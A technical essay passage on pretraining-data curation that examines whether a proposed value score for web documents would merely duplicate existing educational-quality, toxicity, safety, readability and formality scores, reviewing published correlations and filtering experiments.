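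*Edu-QuRating* applies the pairwise method to six aspects of teaching material, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Its filter offers a way to check how far the ratings overlap. The filter kept documents above the median on factual accuracy, lesson engagement and pedagogical structure. Three identical scores would have kept 50% of documents and three unrelated ones 12.5%. The actual figure was 16.1%. For normally distributed scores,

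share kept = 1/8 + (arcsin ρ₁₂ + arcsin ρ₁₃ + arcsin ρ₂₃) / 4π

where each ρ is the correlation between two of the scores. A share of 16.1% implies an average correlation of only about 0.15, even though a single model produced all three. The average could conceal a mixture of positive and negative correlations.

The six ratings overlapped more on a collection of about 15,000 teaching materials from other sources. Educational level had a strong negative correlation with both suitability for primary pupils and engagement, and those two had a strong positive correlation with each other. In a principal component analysis, which identifies the combinations of scores that account for most of the variation, four components explained 95% of the variance in the six ratings.

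The criteria in the engagement rubric are relatable examples, interaction, an inviting tone and memorable imagery, with no mention of age. Material for young children may really be more engaging, or the judge may be rating writing as engaging because it is childish. The same doubt would apply to a value score, because writing for children also tends to be kind.

A value score should differ from a score for factual accuracy, which is one aspect of teaching quality. Accuracy scores for preschool materials appeared to fall into two clusters, which *Edu-QuRating* tentatively attributes to fairy tales and other fantasy. A story about an honest girl could land in the lower cluster because it is made up, but a value score should rank it high.

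### How weak is a correlation below 0.6?

*Meta-rater* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports rank correlations among 25 scores on 200,000 SlimPajama examples. Eleven are simple text statistics, such as word count. Three measure how closely a text resembles books, Wikipedia or mathematical writing. The other eleven are model-based ratings: the FineWeb-Edu score, the four qualities from *QuRating*, ratings of advertising and fluency, and the paper's own ratings of professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness.

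The model-based ratings correlated below 0.6 with most of the other metrics. The team describes such correlations as relatively weak and concludes that the ratings capture distinct aspects of quality. By contrast, statistics such as word count and sentence count correlated above 0.85 with one another, and the three resemblance scores correlated above 0.95 with one another.

That conclusion needs more support than a ceiling of 0.6 can give it. A rank correlation of 0.6 means that two scores share 36% of the variance in their ranks, before any correction for random error. The correction raises the figure quickly:

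| Reliability of both scores | Corrected correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 56% |
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 73% |

At a reliability of 0.7, two scores with an observed correlation of 0.6 would fall in the range that Rönkkö and Cho call a marginal problem. The true reliabilities are unknown. The team's four classifiers reached F1 scores of 87% to 92%, but these measure only agreement with the Llama-3.3-70B ratings the classifiers were trained to reproduce. The observed correlations are at most 0.6, and many may be far lower.

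A bigger problem is that the summary covers only "most" metrics. Each model-based rating is compared with 24 other scores, 14 of which are text statistics or resemblance scores. There is little reason to expect a rating of reasoning to correlate with the number of sentences, for example. The reasoning rating could correlate above 0.6 with all ten other model-based ratings and still correlate below 0.6 with most metrics. The summary is good evidence that model-based ratings measure something word counts don't, which is the team's main point, but it doesn't settle whether reasoning and educational value are distinct.

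A value score with a vague rubric may overlap with educational-quality scores more than any of these do. Zhuang and colleagues report that DataMan used GPT-4-Turbo to evaluate documents on 14 quality criteria. One criterion is an overall score, which correlates highly with the rest, as expected of a score meant to summarize them. If it were simply the average of 13 criteria that correlated at 0.30 with one another, it would correlate at about 0.60 with each of them. Young's pairwise variant runs the same risk of overlap. A rubric about honesty or cruelty would be less likely to overlap in this way.

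Category labels can look even more distinct. WebOrganizer sorts web pages by topic and by format, and the NMI between the two is about 0.10. That is close to the 0.12 that went with a correlation of 0.40 in the earlier two-way example, so the overlap need not be negligible. The comparison is only a guide because WebOrganizer has many more than two categories, and the same caution applies to the 12 categories of *Essential-Web v1.0*. Topic (what a page is about) and format (what kind of page it is) are also different by definition, so we can infer little from their low NMI about two ratings that both run from bad to good.

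### Distinct scores that favor the same pages

Scores can correlate weakly across a corpus and still lead a developer to drop many of the same pages. Wettig and colleagues applied their four scores to 10 million web pages labeled by topic, region and social role, and sampled 10% of the pages with each score. A score unrelated to topic would keep 10% of every topic. All four scores kept 7% of pages from online stores. Three of the four kept more than 10% of pages about university research (16% for facts and trivia, 16% for educational value and 18% for required expertise). Three also kept less than 10% of rappers' pages (8% for writing style and 6% for both educational value and required expertise).

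These effects are mild because the sampling gave low-scoring pages a fair chance of being selected. The imbalances were far larger when the team took only the highest-scoring pages. A value filter could well shift the corpus in the same direction, since shop pages rarely express values and might score low as a result. If so, an educational filter would already have removed much of what the value filter would remove.

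Training results also suggest some overlap. Zhuang and colleagues used nine of the model-based ratings one at a time to choose 30 billion tokens, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each selection. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 43.78% with random selection and between 45.26% and 46.16% with the nine ratings. Selecting for readability raised accuracy by 2.1 points, and selecting for required expertise, which sounds nearly opposite, raised it by 1.5. The ratings may all remove much the same junk, and removing it may produce most of the gain. They might also help in different ways that happen to produce similar averages.

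Combining all 25 scores raised accuracy by 3.23 points over random selection, to 47.01%. The best single score, educational value from *QuRating*, raised it by 2.38 points on its own. To find the best combination, the team trained hundreds of tiny models on data chosen with random weights for the 25 scores, then fitted a regression that predicts a model's error from the weights. Educational value received the largest weight, 5.64%, and writing style received 0.05%, compared with 4% each if all scores were weighted equally.

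The writing-style result is the most instructive for value scores. Used alone, the writing-style score raised accuracy by 2.05 points, more than reasoning or professionalism did, but its weight was almost nil once the other 24 scores were available. A redundant score would show this pattern, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the weights minimize prediction error in tiny models, while the 2.05 points are benchmark accuracy in a larger one. A value filter that added nothing to existing scores could also look successful if developers compared it only with random selection. However, none of the eight benchmarks tests values, so they could not detect the benefit that a value filter is meant to bring.

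### Correlations with the FineWeb-Edu score itself

*Edu-QuRating* compares its six ratings with the FineWeb-Edu score. The correlations range from 0.042 for lesson engagement to 0.326 for suitability for secondary pupils. All six ratings together explain 22.8% of the variance in the FineWeb-Edu score, and the best single rating explains 10.6%. So even ratings that are explicitly about teaching correlate only modestly with an established educational-quality score.

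Every document in the comparison had already passed the FineWeb-Edu filter, and that narrow range of scores lowers the correlations, as Campbell and Fiske warned. The weak correlation between pedagogical structure and the FineWeb-Edu score is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that value scores measure something different, even though honesty or kindness should correlate with the FineWeb-Edu score less than pedagogical structure does.

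A standard formula estimates the correlation in the unfiltered corpus:

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Here r is the correlation after filtering, and u is the spread of the filtering score before filtering divided by its spread afterward. If scores were normally distributed and the filter kept the top 8%, u would be about 2.5. The correlation of 0.326 would become 0.66. The combined correlation for all six ratings would rise from 0.48 to 0.81, so together they would explain about 65% of the variance in the FineWeb-Edu score instead of 23%. The correlation for engagement would rise only to 0.11. These figures are rough because real scores are not normal and the relation may change between junk and good pages. Still, the published correlations are compatible with a good deal of overlap on the raw web, where a developer would apply a value filter.

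A value score that correlates weakly with the FineWeb-Edu score could still measure educational quality, because the FineWeb-Edu score may be a flawed measure of it. The FineWeb-Edu rubric is written for material suited to primary and grade school, but the rating that best predicts the score is suitability for ages 12 to 18. The other five ratings together explain 13.9% of the score's variance.

### When two educational-quality scorers agree

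If the FineWeb-Edu score is imperfect, agreement with a second scorer might show that both measure educational quality. *It's All Training* (2026) introduces SYNTH, a corpus that language models wrote from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, and reports such a check on it. *propella-1* rated SYNTH above other open corpora on educational value. The SYNTH team worried that these ratings might simply favor an encyclopedic style, so they ran the FineWeb-Edu classifier on 100 English documents from each of six corpora.

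| Corpus | Main content | Mean score (0–5) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | Model-written questions, reasoning and answers | 2.23 | 2.10–2.35 |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality part | Filtered web pages | 1.72 | 1.56–1.88 |
| FineWiki | Wikipedia | 1.64 | 1.49–1.79 |
| Common Corpus | Open texts, including older and scientific works | 1.49 | 1.36–1.62 |
| FinePDFs | PDF documents | 1.34 | 1.19–1.49 |
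| FineWeb | Web pages | 1.21 | 1.09–1.33 |

The order of the six corpora matches the one from propella-1. They can be ordered in 720 ways, so the match is unlikely to be luck, although several neighbors in the table have overlapping intervals. The team also notes that FineWiki, the most encyclopedic corpus, did not come first.

This is evidence of convergent validity for whole corpora, but not for individual documents, which are what a filter has to choose between. The averages for six corpora could correlate perfectly even if the two scorers' ratings were unrelated within each corpus.

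It also leaves the concern about style mostly unresolved. FineWiki's third place is evidence against a simple preference for Wikipedia, but SYNTH consists of explanations written by language models, and both scorers learned their ratings from language models. If those models rate orderly explanatory prose highly, both scorers will have learned to do the same. The FineWeb-Edu rubric encourages this by rewarding clear writing, so any scorer that applies it faithfully will give a badly written page a lower score even if the lesson is good. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses the rubric for other languages, adding only information about the language.

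A page's subject matter, like its style, can distort its score. Wettig and colleagues found that some pages with high scores for educational value were about schools or universities but had no educational content. Similarly, a value scorer could give a high score to a charity's fundraising page or a company's statement of its values because the page discusses good conduct, even though it doesn't show any.

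One could test whether value scores repeat educational-quality scores by writing the same facts as a chatty forum post and as an encyclopedia entry, then seeing which scores change. Adding a value score from a third language model would not answer the question, because all three models might give higher scores to the same tidy prose.

### An overlap that anyone could compute

A public dataset may contain the closest thing to the missing correlation between value scores and educational-quality scores. *propella-1*'s 18 properties include educational value and content safety, each on a five-level scale. Others cover writing quality, information density, depth of reasoning, audience level, commercial bias, how quickly a text will date, and the presence of personal information. None of the 18 is a value rating. Content safety is the closest, but a safety score cannot distinguish a good document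 from a harmless one.

The developers used these properties to audit Nemotron-CC, which a set of classifiers had sorted into five quality tiers. They rated 10,000 documents from each tier. Higher tiers had better writing and denser information on average, but even the top tier contained heavy marketing, thin content and incomplete pages. The developers take this as proof that one score cannot capture everything that matters. That seems right, but any classifier that makes mistakes will let some marketing through, so the result alone does not show that commercial bias is a separate attribute. Showing that would require comparing how often it occurs in the top tier with how often it would occur there from classifier error alone.

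The same team has released annotations for just over three billion documents, each with all 18 ratings and an identifier that links it to the original text. A researcher could use these ratings to measure how educational value and safety relate without running a model, by counting the documents in each of the 25 combinations of the two scales and calculating a rank correlation from the counts. The files hold only labels and short descriptions, so an ordinary computer could handle a large sample.

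The German part of FineWeb-2 would be a better corpus than the release's English web pages, because it has not gone through an educational filter. The English pages come only from the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC, where earlier filtering has already narrowed the range of quality. About 0.6% of the 496 million German documents have a high educational-value rating. That is some three million documents, enough to see how many of them the model also rates as unsafe.

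NMI would be a poor measure of how closely safety and educational value are related. If 98% of pages were safe and the five educational levels were equally common, the NMI between safety (as a yes-or-no label) and educational value could not exceed about 0.11, however closely the two were related. Comparing the share of unsafe pages that have high educational value with the share of safe pages that do would be more informative.

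One result hints that value scores and educational-quality scores can differ. Using propella-1's ratings, *It's All Training* finds that Wikipedia-derived text matches SYNTH on safety but falls behind on reasoning, while cleaned web corpora show the reverse pattern. These are again differences between whole corpora, and reasoning is not the same as educational value, though both raise a text's score on an educational rubric.

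A correlation from the released ratings would also have the weakness of the within-judge figures in the previous section, because one model gives all 18 ratings in a single pass. Its developers checked it against Gemini-3-Pro on 3,000 documents but not against people, and they acknowledge that the two models could share biases. The safety ratings are further complicated because some commercial models refused to label harmful documents for the training set, and people labeled a small number by hand instead.

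A second scorer would help with the shared-judge problem. The release includes English documents from FinePDFs, and the FineWeb-Edu classifier is public, so a researcher could correlate propella-1's safety scores for those documents with the classifier's educational-quality scores. The difference between that correlation and the one obtained when propella-1 supplies both scores would give a rough estimate of how much the shared judge contributes.

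Adding a real value score would take a little more work. A researcher could have 10,000 of the same documents rated under a written value rubric, then use the identifiers to match each new rating to the existing 18, which include educational value, writing quality and safety. With that many documents, the standard error of a correlation would be about 0.01.

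## Is a value score a toxicity score in reverse?

Most value rubrics would penalize cruelty and hatred, and toxicity classifiers look for insults, threats and hostility toward groups. A value score could therefore be little more than a toxicity score in reverse. Moral Foundations Theory gives this idea some support. Its care foundation, as *Analyzing Toxicity in Open Source Software Communications* (2024) summarizes it, favors kindness and compassion and condemns cruelty and aggression. If bad values on the web are mostly expressed as abuse, a value score would add little to a toxicity score.

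The argument against treating a value score as a toxicity score in reverse is that pages with low toxicity scores can differ widely in their values. A page without abuse may express good values, no values, or bad values in polite language, as a courteous racist essay does. A page full of swearing may also score as toxic even though it describes a brave act.

In an invented corpus of 1,000 pages, 50 are abusive. Of these, 45 express bad values and five express good ones. Of the other 950, 100 express good values, 50 express bad values politely, and 800 express none. If value is scored +1 for good, 0 for none and −1 for bad, and toxicity is scored 1 for abusive pages and 0 for the rest, the two scores correlate at −0.42. A toxicity filter would remove 45 of the 95 pages with bad values. But the toxicity score would not help a developer who wants to repeat good documents rather than remove bad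 ones, because good pages make up 10.5% of the corpus both before and after filtering.

### The few direct measurements

Nobody appears to have published a correlation between value ratings and toxicity scores for web documents. *The Moral Consistency Pipeline* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2025) reports the nearest figure, a correlation of −0.81 between ethics and toxicity. That figure is for answers that GPT-4-Turbo and DeepSeek gave to 500 automatically generated prompts on fairness, privacy, coercion and similar subjects.

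That looks like strong evidence for the reversal, but toxicity is an ingredient of their composite ethics score:

ethics = 0.30 × lexical integrity + 0.35 × semantic safety + 0.35 × reasoning coherence

semantic safety = 1 − σ(0.85 × toxicity)

Here σ is the logistic function, so semantic safety falls as toxicity rises. If the reported correlation uses this composite, and its three parts are unrelated and vary equally, the formula alone would produce a correlation with toxicity of about −0.60. The other two parts have little to do with values. Lexical integrity concerns the wording, and reasoning coherence is the cosine similarity between the prompt and the answer, a measure of how similar their content is. An answer that calmly agreed with a cruel suggestion could score well on both. The −0.81 correlation is therefore very little evidence of how a constitution-based value score would relate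 to toxicity.

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions*, measured moral language only in posts flagged as toxic, so we can't tell from their data whether it is more or less common in those posts than in the rest. They ran 726,566 original X posts, written in the five weeks around the 2024 US presidential election, through an OpenAI moderation model, which flagged 110,413 (15.2%), most often for harassment. They then applied MoralBERT, a set of classifiers that score text for both sides of each moral foundation, such as care and harm, to the flagged posts but not to the other 616,153.

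Their results do raise the possibility that some value labels increase with toxicity. Posts that took a political side contained more harmful content than neutral ones, and in toxic posts the left and the right often drew on the same moral foundations. This is unsurprising, because people often insult political opponents by accusing them of cheating, betrayal or cruelty. A label that records which values a text invokes could therefore correlate positively with toxicity, while a rating of how good those values are could correlate negatively on the same posts. Researchers who report such a correlation should say which kind of value score they used.

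### Toxic documents that score well on quality

There is more evidence on how toxicity relates to text quality. This is relevant because a value score might reflect how good or bad a document seems overall. If documents varied along a single scale from good to bad, toxic documents would also tend to be badly written.

Longpre and colleagues compared toxicity and quality scores on C4, without its original bad-word filter, and on the Pile, a collection of 22 sources that includes web pages, books, research papers, code and legal texts. They measured toxicity with Perspective API and quality with the older classifier that favors text resembling Wikipedia and books. Highly toxic documents had higher average quality scores than documents with low toxicity. When documents were sorted by quality instead, there was little visible difference in profanity, toxicity or sexual content.

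Books account for much of this. In the Pile, they contain far more profanity, toxicity and sexual content than the average document, but they also score high on quality. Wikipedia scores even higher on quality, at three times the Pile's average, but has half the average profanity. Length may also play a part. Highly toxic documents were about 2.5 times as long as the average in C4 and 3.5 times as long in the Pile, and a long document has more room for an offensive passage. Quality and toxicity also both fell in more recent versions of C4, though toxicity fell only slightly.

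These are comparisons of group averages, not correlations, but they are good evidence that documents don't fall on a single scale from bad to good. They also suggest that value and toxicity scores should differ on books that depict cruelty without endorsing it. A toxicity classifier reacts to a slur in a novel whether the author endorses it or gives it to a villain. A value scorer should distinguish these cases, though doing so reliably would be hard in a long book. One could test this by having a value scorer rate the most toxic tenth of the Pile's books. If nearly all of them got low ratings, including those that plainly condemn the cruelty they depict, the scorer would be behaving like a toxicity classifier.

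### What the two kinds of filter did to trained models

Longpre and colleagues also trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age of the data, its sources or the filter. In the filtering experiments, they removed documents above different toxicity thresholds or below different quality thresholds, and ran each filter in reverse to remove the least toxic or the highest-quality documents. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further on a specific task) and compared them on question-answering datasets from many fields.

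| Documents removed from C4 | Data left | Average change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality, mild filter | 91% | +2.5% |
| Lowest quality, stricter filter | 73% | +1.2% |
| Highest quality | 73% | −3.1% |
| Most toxic, mild filter | 95% | −0.7% |
| Most toxic, stricter filter | 76% | −2.0% |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7% |

Longpre and colleagues note that toxicity filtering may have hurt performance simply because it left less text to train on. But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because a quality filter that removed slightly more of C4 (27%, against 24% for the toxicity filter) raised average performance.

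The filters also had opposite effects on toxic generation. The team prompted the models with the beginnings of texts, some of them designed to elicit bias about gender, race or religion, and counted how many continuations Perspective rated as highly toxic. Removing toxic documents made such continuations less common, and removing low-quality documents made them more common. But the models whose data had been most heavily filtered for toxicity were also the worst at recognizing toxic language, and the best were those trained on data from which the least toxic documents had been removed.

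Removing the highest-quality documents also increased toxic generation, so the effect does not change steadily with document quality, and quality filters do not simply concentrate toxic text. The experiments on the Pile's sources are easier to interpret. Leaving out books, 6.9% of the data, cut the toxic-generation measure by 6.2% and question answering by 2.7%. Leaving out Wikipedia, about 2% of the data, raised toxic generation by 4.2% and barely affected question answering. A quality filter would favor both sources, so its effect on toxicity depends partly on how much it keeps of each.

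Perspective both selected the toxic documents and graded the models' output, which may exaggerate how well toxicity filtering worked. A model could have learned to avoid whatever Perspective in particular scores as toxic. The models are also small and date from 2023.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes adding text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, to the pretraining data of small models. Scores on standard tests barely changed as the share of 4chan text rose to 25%. In one evaluation, accuracy was 31.2% with no toxic data and 32.8% with 20%. If abuse itself makes so little difference, the models in the 2023 toxicity-filtering experiments may have scored lower because the filter also removed novels and other long, well-written documents. The studies differ in too many ways to be sure. If this explanation is right, a value filter that copied a toxicity score would cause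 the same losses, and one that could distinguish cruel writing from writing that depicts cruelty might avoid some of them.

### Toxicity detectors disagree with one another

Longpre and colleagues used Perspective for their toxicity scores. Stranisci and Hardmeier compared Perspective with profanity-check, which was once used to filter the Pile, and a FastText classifier trained on comments from a Jigsaw dataset. They drew five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from the August 2024 Common Crawl and looked only at text that mentioned a person listed in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia.

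Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and FastText 2,649. Profanity-check also flagged 90% of Perspective's sentences, and FastText flagged 77% of them. Profanity-check and FastText overlapped much less with each other. Both flagged about 950 sentences, which is 35.8% of FastText's total and about a quarter of the roughly 3,860 sentences that at least one of them flagged.

There is no single toxicity score for a value score to reverse. Two toxicity detectors can agree on only a quarter of the documents that either removes, so equally low agreement between a value filter and a toxicity filter would not prove that they measure different things. A comparison of a value score with toxicity should use at least two toxicity scorers and report how well those agree with each other. Thresholds matter too, because Perspective's list would have been longer with a cut-off below the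 0.8 that Stranisci and Hardmeier chose.

Word lists differed even more in what they matched. The list behind C4's original filter mostly matched words about sex. A list derived from Hatebase, a collection of hate-speech terms, mostly matched words about race, but its five most frequent matches also included "slave" and "married to". An article praising someone who campaigned against slavery could therefore count as hateful under that list. A value scorer should rate the article highly, and a lower score would reflect its vocabulary.

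Stranisci and Hardmeier also checked whether quality filters remove toxic text as a side effect. They built two simple classifiers to distinguish good documents from random web pages. One was trained with Wikipedia as the good documents, and the other with OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Enrichment is the share of toxic sentences that survive a filter divided by the share of all sentences that survive. A value above 1 means that toxic text makes up a larger part of the data after filtering than before.

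| Good documents came from | All sentences kept | Toxic sentences kept | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 85% | 90.5% | 1.06 |
| OpenWebText | 55% | 69.3% | 1.26 |

If 100 of every 10,000 sentences were toxic, the OpenWebText filter would leave 69 toxic sentences among 5,500, raising their share from 1% to 1.26%. For the Wikipedia filter, Stranisci and Hardmeier give 90.5% in their table but 93.5% in their text. The higher figure would make the enrichment 1.10, so the discrepancy does not change the conclusion that these filters do not preferentially remove toxic text.

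Two features of the experiment may inflate the enrichment. Sentences that name well-known people are probably more likely to come from news and entertainment pages, where competent writing about crime, sex and scandal is common. Also, a sentence counted as toxic if the word lists or classifiers flagged it, so some of the "toxic" sentences that passed the quality filters may have been harmless statements about people's marriages. The result agrees in direction with the C4 and Pile comparisons, but the 1.26 figure may not hold for web text in general.

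### Would an educational-quality score behave differently?

The quality classifiers in both of these studies give higher scores to text that resembles certain sources, including adult novels and pages that were popular on Reddit. A classifier like FineWeb-Edu's instead scores text on how well it suits schools. It is less likely to give a crude novel or a celebrity scandal a high score, so it might penalize toxic text more than the classifiers in these studies did. But it could also give a high score to a history lesson about a massacre, which a toxicity classifier might flag.

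Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Data Everywhere*, used a quality classifier a little closer to FineWeb-Edu's, because it was trained on labeled web pages instead of a favored source. They trained separate classifiers for quality, toxicity, subject and type of document, and ran them on more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots. Adult pages and online communities were mostly low in quality and had the highest share of toxic content, as one would expect if toxicity were the reverse of quality. But pages on what the team calls sensitive subjects had the third-highest share of high-quality pages of any subject and also scored high on toxicity. Most were news articles, which the team describes as well-written reports on topics such as war and protests.

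A correlation across the whole web would average these groups, so its size would depend on how much of each the corpus contains. The same would be true of the correlation between value and toxicity scores. The two could be closely related on an abusive forum, but a careful report of an atrocity is toxic only in its subject matter, and its value rating should be neutral or better. Separate correlations for forums, news and fiction would be far more informative than one overall figure.

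Parmar and colleagues also used the labels to decide how often each group of pages should appear in training. With quality labels, average accuracy on a set of standard tests rose from 56.8% to between 57.2% and 57.9%. With toxicity labels, it fell to between 53.6% and 55.0%. When they used both labels, choosing training text that resembled high-quality, low-toxicity pages, accuracy was 55.6%, compared with 54.9% for unselected text. This suggests the two scores carry different information, though the differences in accuracy are small.

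### Safety scores cover more than toxicity

A safety score is more likely than a toxicity score to measure the same thing as a value score, because it is meant to catch politely written harm as well as abuse. The safety classifier that later projects have used at scale is SafeLM, which Maini and colleagues built for *Safety Pretraining*. Its labels come from GPT-4o-mini, which gave each page a score and a short reason. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to assign the highest level that applies rather than add up points, so one hateful paragraph should be enough to give a long page a harmful rating.

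The rubric covers much more than toxicity. A page can score 1 for mild profanity and 2 for a minor insult. It can also score 2 for giving mild medical or financial advice without a disclaimer, or for briefly mentioning political or religious beliefs. Insults to social groups appear at level 3, conspiracy theories and extremist beliefs at level 4, and hate speech, instructions for illegal acts and disclosure of personal information at level 5.

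Some of these rules would make safety and value scores disagree where one might expect them to agree. A church newsletter about feeding the homeless could get a 2 for mentioning religion, although a value score should rate it very highly. The rubric puts strong profanity at level 4, so the profane account of a rescue might score as badly as an extremist tract if the scorer doesn't think the swearing has to be aimed at someone. The earlier expectation that a safety score would penalize that account only mildly may therefore be wrong for this rubric.

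Two filters missed most of the pages that GPT-4o-mini rated unsafe. Maini and colleagues ran profanity-check, the profanity checker once used for the Pile, on pages with safety scores from GPT-4o-mini, where higher scores mean less safe. It flagged 3.1% of the pages that scored 1 or more, and 9.3% of those that scored 3 or more, meaning at least moderately unsafe. Llama Guard, Meta's safety model for chatbot conversations, flagged 10.4% and 26.5%. These figures depend on GPT-4o-mini's scores being right, and profanity-check is a crude tool. Even so, a value score that agreed closely with these safety scores could hardly be profanity-check's score in reverse.

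The finished classifier is closer to a toxicity score than its rubric suggests. FineWeb contains little abuse, so Maini and colleagues trained one version on 30,000 of its pages plus 3,000 examples from 4chan, 3,000 from the ToxiGen collection of hateful statements, and 3,000 toxic comments from a Jigsaw dataset. Nearly a quarter of that version's training data was therefore toxic in the ordinary sense. The FastText detector discussed above also learned from Jigsaw data, so some of its agreement with a safety classifier trained this way would come from shared training data.

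### What the audit of SafeLM found

Minder and colleagues used one version of the SafeLM classifier to choose the documents for their value reflections. To check how often the classifier was right, they had Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, rescore samples of the documents it had scored 3 or more.

| SafeLM score | Share of documents | Result of the second scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (safe) | 77.4% | Not checked |
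| 1–2 | 17.9% | Not checked |
| 3 (moderate) | 2.7% | 85% got a lower score |
| 4 (significant) | 1.0% | 98% got a lower score |
| 5 (severe) | 1.0% | 2.7% confirmed, 61% benign |

The last row comes from 975 documents, and "benign" means a score of 0 or 1. The project treated a score of 3 or more as harmful. On the second scoring, at least 85% of the documents that had first scored 3 fell below 3, as did at least 61% of those that had first scored 5. Weighted by how common each score is, at least 62% of all the documents the classifier had marked as harmful scored below 3 the second time.

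Typical false alarms were domain ownership records, lists of piracy keywords, spam, chemical safety data sheets, and source code. The rubric itself may explain some of these, since domain records often contain names and addresses, and disclosing personal information scores a 5. Training also contributed, because Maini and colleagues weighted mistakes on unsafe pages up to 100 times more heavily to miss as little unsafe text as possible. Minder and colleagues accepted the false alarms because they only led to an unnecessary reflection on a harmless page.

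No person checked the documents in the audit, so part of the disagreement may come from Claude being more lenient than GPT-4o-mini. The audit also excluded documents with scores below 3, so the number of harmful documents that the classifier missed is unknown.

Errors on this scale could make a value score correlate weakly with a safety score even if both used the same definition of harm. Suppose a value scorer flagged exactly the documents that Claude would confirm as severe, and SafeLM had missed none of them. Because Claude confirms only 2.7% of the documents SafeLM labels severe, the two flags would correlate at about √0.027, or 0.16. That low correlation could be mistaken for evidence that value scores measure something new, when it would mostly reflect domain records and spam that SafeLM had wrongly labeled severe.

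The same errors could create a correlation with educational quality where none exists. Suppose severely harmful pages are just as educational as other pages, averaging 1.2 out of 5. If 61 of every 100 pages flagged as severe are really spam, code and the like, averaging 0.2, the flagged pages will average about 0.6. Harmful text would then appear to be half as educational as the rest. The usual correction for unreliability can't fix this, because it assumes random errors, and these occur mainly on pages that also get low educational-quality scores.

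For a comparison with educational quality, the original labels would be better than the classifier's scores. GPT-4o-mini's safety labels and Llama's educational ratings come from the same sample of FineWeb, so a researcher could match them page by page and calculate the correlation. Using labels from different models avoids the problem of a shared judge, but doesn't remove every bias the models have in common.

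Pages with a safety score of 0, which made up 77.4% of the documents that Minder and colleagues scored, would be the most revealing test of a value score. If two independent value scorers agreed on which of these safe pages express good values, and educational quality did not explain their agreement, they would be measuring something that a reversed toxicity score can't. If they agreed only about the harmful pages, a value score would be close to a toxicity score in reverse.

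## How much of a value score is readability, formality or sentiment?

Two value scorers might rank harmless pages similarly only because both give higher scores to short sentences, correct English or a cheerful tone. Readability, formality and sentiment scores already measure those attributes with little computation. No known published study compares any of the three with a broad value score on web documents, so the evidence is indirect. Readability should be the easiest to distinguish from values, because its formulas don't measure meaning. Sentiment should be the hardest, because people often express their values by praising or condemning something.

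### Readability

The Flesch–Kincaid formula given earlier uses only words per sentence and syllables per word. For example, this invented story has 3 sentences, 22 words and 29 syllables, which gives a grade of 2.8: "A cashier found a wallet under the counter. It held three hundred dollars. She called the owner and gave it all back."

A more formal version might be "Having discovered a wallet containing three hundred dollars beneath the counter, a cashier telephoned its owner and returned the full amount." This sentence has 21 words and 37 syllables, and its grade is 13.4. If the plain version instead ended with "She told no one and kept it all herself," its grade would still be 2.8, because the new ending has as many words and syllables as the old one.

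| Version | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Grade | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.3 | 1.32 | 2.8 | Honest |
| Stiff | 21.0 | 1.76 | 13.4 | Honest |
| Plain, new ending | 7.3 | 1.32 | 2.8 | Dishonest |

Rewording the text changed its readability grade by more than ten school years, even though the cashier's actions stayed the same. The grade did not change when a new ending reversed what she did.

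Value scores and readability could still correlate across a corpus if both depend on subject matter. *Flesch-Kincaid Readability Depends Only on the Topic Distribution in Long Texts* (2026) analyzes the formula under topic models, which treat a document as words drawn at random from a mixture of subjects. As the text gets longer, its average word length approaches a number set by the mixture. The paper warns that filtering by reading grade can therefore disadvantage particular subjects and genres. The result holds for the model but only roughly for the web, because real writers can choose short sentences for any subject. If a value score correlated at 0.40 with some feature of a page's subject, and reading grade correlated at 0.60 with the same feature, the value score and grade would correlate at 0.24 with no other connection between them.

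Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *GneissWeb*, ran into differences between subjects when they filtered FineWeb down to about 10 trillion tokens at IBM. They tried several readability formulas, including Flesch–Kincaid, and got the best results from one called McAlpine-EFLAW:

score = (words + words of three letters or fewer) / sentences

A lower score means easier text. The three cashier stories score 10.3, 27.0 and 10.7, so her conduct affects this score almost as little as it affects Flesch–Kincaid. On FineWeb, pages about science, education, technology and health had a different score distribution from pages overall, with harder text on average. A single threshold would have removed good pages on those subjects, so the team set a more lenient one for them. Also applying a more lenient threshold to news, politics, business and personal finance made the trained models worse.

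To test the filter, the team trained two 1.4-billion-parameter models on 35 billion tokens each. The model trained on ordinary FineWeb averaged 51.94% on eight benchmarks, and the one trained on the filtered version averaged 53.20%. The 1.26-point gain is probably not chance, because in a similar comparison by the same team, the scores of models trained on different samples of FineWeb had a standard deviation of 0.39 points. But the gain may be somewhat inflated, because the team adjusted the thresholds to get the best benchmark results.

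Emami Gohari and colleagues had no value score, and their benchmarks don't test values. Their finding about categories is still a reason to compare value and readability scores within each category, as with toxicity. Otherwise, a value scorer that rates health pages highly could seem to favor hard-to-read text.

Readability formulas are a rough guide to how easy people find a text. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) compared many readability measures with human judgments on five datasets. The rank correlations for the Automated Readability Index, one such formula, ranged from −0.33 to 0.56. Meta-rater's readability rating, which comes from a trained classifier, did worse, at −0.17 to 0.14, possibly because it gave most of the texts the same rating. A value score could easily be unrelated to such measures and still favor text that people find easy.

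### Formality

A formality classifier learns from sentences labelled formal or informal to estimate the probability that a sentence is formal. One widely used training set, GYAFC, contains about 135,000 informal and 144,000 formal sentences, according to *Style Locality for Controllable Generation with kNN Language Models* (2023). All of them concern either entertainment and music or family and relationships. Many come in pairs, with an informal sentence from Yahoo Answers and a person's formal rewrite of it. The two sentences in a pair mean much the same, so the classifier has to rely mostly on wording to tell them apart.

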